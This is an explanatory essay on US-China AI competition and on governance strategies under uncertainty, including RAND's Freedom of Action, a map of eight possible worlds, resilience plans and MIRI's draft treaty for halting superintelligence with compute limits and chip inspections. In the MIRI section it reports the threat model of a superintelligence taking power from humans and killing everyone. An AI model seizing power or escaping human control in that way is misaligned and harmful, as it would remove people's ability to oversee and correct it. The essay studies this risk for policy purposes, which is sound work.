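The history of the atomic bomb shows why it is hard to tell at the time whether a race is real. American scientists began the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but by the end of the war Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union started a small project soon afterwards and turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. By trying to win a mostly imaginary race with Germany, the United States had helped to start one with the Soviet Union.

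Szilard wanted secrecy to keep fission research from Germany, but the absence of published papers also led the Soviet physicist Flyorov to conclude that the American work had become secret. If American AI companies suddenly stop publishing on a subject, Chinese scientists can draw the same conclusion.

The order of events would be useful evidence of whether talk of an AI race has helped to create one. If China moved its best researchers to a guarded site and put most of its chips under one command before the United States did anything similar, that would support people who say they are only describing a race. If China did so a few months after an American project began, that would strengthen the critics' case but not prove it, since both governments might be reacting to the same breakthrough.

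Internal documents would help more, because they could show whether Chinese officials were responding to American speeches, to chip controls or to what the models could do. Historians may see them in thirty years. Until then, outsiders can watch whether China's behaviour changes when American policy changes but the technology doesn't. If the incident channel and the dialogue come into regular use, and China still starts buying every chip it can get, it would be much harder to blame American rhetoric.

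## What should states do if nobody knows whether a lead would be decisive?

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows whether a lead would be decisive. A crash programme to reach superintelligence makes sense mainly if a lead would be decisive, and threats to sabotage a rival depend on much the same belief. Since 2025 several groups have looked for strategies that would still be sensible if that belief is wrong. RAND wants the United States to keep as many options open as it can, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants every country to stop pursuing superintelligence before the answer is known.

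### RAND's "Freedom of Action"

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (September 2026) recommends "Freedom of Action", a strategy of spending money now so that the government can still change course later. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises the paper in *Import AI 473* (2026). The strategy aims for both a geopolitical advantage for the United States and humanity's survival "with agency", meaning that people still make the important decisions. These goals could conflict, because the safest course might mean giving up the American lead.

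The government would pay for safety research and prepare people for disruption from AI. It would build tools to see what AI can do at home and abroad and verify any agreement it later makes. It would also overhaul its security agencies and write "break-glass" plans for a crisis. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that rival countries need a security arrangement stable enough for anyone to build the rest.

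RAND compares seven strategies that the United States might end up choosing:

- **Dominance:** the United States leads and suppresses other countries' AI.
- **Co-development:** it leads a group, including China, that pools computing power and builds a safe superintelligence together.
- **Preparedness:** it relies on voluntary commitments, outside testing and incident reports, and gets better at recovering from accidents.
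- **Moratorium:** it seeks a verified global halt above set limits.
- **Deterrence:** it halts its own most advanced work and stops foreign programmes from going further, destroying them if necessary.
- **Continuity of society:** if everything else fails, it builds hardened, self-sufficient settlements so that some people survive.
- **Acceleration:** it trusts markets and competition to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful.

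The right choice depends on five things officials don't know: how close dangerous AI is, whether people can coexist with it, whether countries would cooperate to restrain it, whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme.

Dominance is the best strategy for American power if the danger is distant, coexistence is possible, other countries won't accept restraint, a lead would be decisive, and the United States could hold its rivals back.

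Now suppose the danger is close and people can't coexist with a superintelligence. If countries will cooperate, the answer is a moratorium. If they won't, but the United States can suppress their programmes, the answer is deterrence. If neither is possible, only the settlements remain. In this case it hardly matters whether a lead would be decisive, because the winner would lose control of the AI that gave it the lead. Research on whether people can control advanced AI could therefore resolve more of the policy argument than further research on submarines.

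Short timelines can support opposite strategies. RAND reasons that a close danger favours buying time. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin and colleagues (2024) find that seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable when timelines are short, particularly if cooperation looks unlikely. Both can be right, because a short timeline leaves a state less time before its own AI becomes dangerous and before its rival's AI arrives.

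Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. The comparison was a little unfair by September, when officials were examining unreleased models and holding some back. But they had built few of the tools RAND wants.

If takeoff is slow, following Freedom of Action costs mainly money, and much of the spending would be useful anyway, but if takeoff is fast, the government could lose its options while still studying them. Crisis plans would help only if officials had agreed beforehand on what evidence would make them act. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was so uncertain that an official could easily have read it as a reason to wait.

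### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, offer a simpler framework in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They describe eight possible worlds, based on two answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models.

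| World | Superintelligence soon? | Copying | China racing? | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls as far as possible |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the lead and slow down when safety requires it |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep up, but put defences and resilience first |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
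| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research and industry for a long contest |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and prosperity |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps as open-source models |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete mainly on getting countries to adopt American AI |

Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to pick the world they think most likely, then check how each policy would turn out in the worst ones. They should also ask which policies they could reverse. Publishing model weights might be wise in World 7 and disastrous in World 1, and a government that guessed wrong could never recall them. Similarly, the United States can't take back chips it has sold but can sell withheld ones later, which favours waiting. But withholding them encourages China to build its own chip industry, which would also be hard to undo.

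On current evidence, World 4 seems the closest match if superintelligence is near. Chinese developers have usually been months rather than years behind, and there is little public sign that Beijing is racing for superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman think the case for holding back is somewhat stronger in World 4, though they warn that China might race in secret. If AI hits its limits soon, the closest match is World 8, where a country that slowed down would mostly lose sales and influence. Even a clear lead might bring little in that world. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning the AI race guarantees no benefit unless a country knows how to turn better AI into something it wants, such as profit or military victory.

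The map has two weaknesses. Its three questions aren't independent, as Sullivan and Feldman partly acknowledge. For example, a Manhattan Project meant as insurance against World 1 might prompt China to start racing. The map also leaves out whether a superintelligence would be safe. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that strategists could add that question once superintelligence is clearly within reach, but in a fast takeoff that might leave only months to answer it.

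### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims to get the United States to AGI without a strategic disaster, whichever country gets there first. Their goal is neither to win the race nor to slow it. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI made possible.

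Mazarr, also at RAND, has a similar plan called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep its own models competitive, and scatter, harden or hide its data centres. It would strengthen cyberdefences across society and rehearse running essential services when computers fail.

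If takeoff is slow, this strategy is probably the best value of those here. Hospitals and power companies need better defences whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, and the main added drawback is that scattering data centres costs money and makes them less efficient.

But Mazarr's plan openly assumes a gradual takeoff. If a rival's AI could design a new weapon every few weeks, defences that take years to build would protect against the wrong weapons. A country can also survive everything its rivals do and still lose control of its own AI. Mazarr includes research on controlling AI in his idea of resilience, but Frelinger and Mueller don't want to restrict the pace of progress, so they would have to hope that such research kept up with it.

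### The case for stopping

Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at MIRI, think in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the main danger doesn't depend on which country would win. They believe developers are on course to build a superintelligence without understanding how it works or being able to give it the goals they want. They expect it to take power from humans and probably kill everyone. Solving the problem could take decades, so they want a worldwide halt until researchers have good reason to think development can continue safely.

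They compare the halt with a US national project, the current light regulation, and a stand-off based on threats of sabotage. They rate the halt as having a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. They rate the national project as high risk on all of these except misuse. The ratings are their own judgements, and the one for war under a halt seems too low, because enforcing a halt might mean attacking a country that refused to stop.

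Barnett and Scher accept that governments aren't ready to agree to this. For now they ask for an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments stop dangerous AI work if they decided to. People who doubt that AI will turn on its makers could support the switch too, since the same tools would help against terrorists.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through a council on which each had a veto, and would press every other country to join. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without formally signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

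The treaty would bar developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for V3. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models.

Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and put the registered chips in places open to inspection. Each country would then have to update its register at least every 90 days. Governments would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

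### How would inspectors catch a cheat?

The limits on training and on unregistered chips work together. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate they would take almost two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break it.

A government could hide many more chips. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ operations, a number chosen only for illustration. The table applies the same rate to three sizes of secret data centre. It also shows the effect if better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues say has happened historically.

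| Hidden H100s | With today's methods | After 2 more years of research | After 5 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 years | 3.4 years | 7 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 4 months | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 16 weeks | 12 days | 11 hours |

With today's methods, anyone cheating on the treaty would need either a site too big to hide easily or a lot of time. After five years of ordinary research, 1,000 chips in a warehouse would be enough. Scher and colleagues therefore think they have to restrict research, although they dislike doing it. If AI makes methods improve faster, as METR's findings suggest, the treaty would become unworkable sooner.

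Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by comparing sales records with what inspectors found, watching for unexplained electricity use, and demanding surprise inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding chips and checking what known chips are doing as separate tasks. A country could pass every check on its known chips while hiding others.

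Secret research is harder to find. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so inspectors could interview them and governments could reward whistleblowers. An unfamiliar method in an approved training run would also be evidence that someone had broken the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that AI is likely to automate much of their work. Automation could help inspectors, because automated researchers run on chips that inspectors can monitor. But it would also let a state cheat with fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

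If inspectors caught a country cheating, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its AI programme. A halt is therefore still backed by a threat of sabotage, much as MAIM is, but governments would have agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation and given inspectors a way to look for one.

### Would rivals cheat anyway?

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes him and argues that the two countries could slow down together without trusting each other. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American company building it than a Chinese company.

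That gives China a reason to want the United States to stop, but it doesn't show that China would stop too. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of countries banning a dangerous technology, but the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspections, so this example supports verifying that countries comply with a ban more than it supports trusting them to do so.

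The more a state would gain by winning alone, the more reliable inspections have to be. In the payoffs used earlier from Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 and a race is worth 1. Suppose China values winning alone at 15, so it would rather cheat successfully than see both sides hold back, and suppose the treaty collapses into a race if inspectors catch the cheating in time. Cheating is then worse on average than restraint if the chance of being caught is above 36 per cent. If winning alone is worth 100, because a lead would be decisive, that chance has to be above 91 per cent.

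But suppose Chinese leaders aren't sure whether a lead would be decisive. If they see a 20 per cent chance that winning is worth 100 and an 80 per cent chance that it is worth 5, a 61 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter them. Such doubt makes a halt easier to enforce, so American talk of a decisive lead undermines enforcement.

Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues argue that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI, and one proposal is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. MIRI's treaty limits both, so it doesn't need to separate them. That makes compliance easier to check, but states would have to give up more to join.

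*AI 2040*, by AI Futures, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, tries to weaken the motive for cheating instead. In this scenario, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately leave their computing power open to destruction by one another. A country with no secret methods has less of a lead to exploit. But publishing everything would give a secret project the latest ideas, a problem Scher and colleagues want to solve by banning the research.

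### Time to prepare

If takeoff is slow, a halt could make people wait decades for medicines and other benefits in order to prevent a danger that governments would have had time to manage. The United States would also give up its lead, and inspectors might leak company secrets, as Scher and colleagues admit.

If takeoff is fast, the treaty may come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before agreeing on the START nuclear treaty of 1991. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate, which would at least show that it was serious. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

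They also wanted countries to stop before AI could do much AI research. Once it can, they write, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. AI already seems to be making Anthropic's research much faster, so negotiators starting from the 2025 draft would probably need to add those controls.

The Off Switch is easier to defend than an immediate halt, and RAND's Freedom of Action also includes building tools to verify an agreement. Registering large groups of chips would cost little compared with stopping research, and it would help enforce export controls even without a treaty. But a registry would conflict with Mazarr's plan to scatter and hide data centres, because an attacker could use it to choose targets. Governments would have to decide which sites to disclose, and to whom, before building many more.
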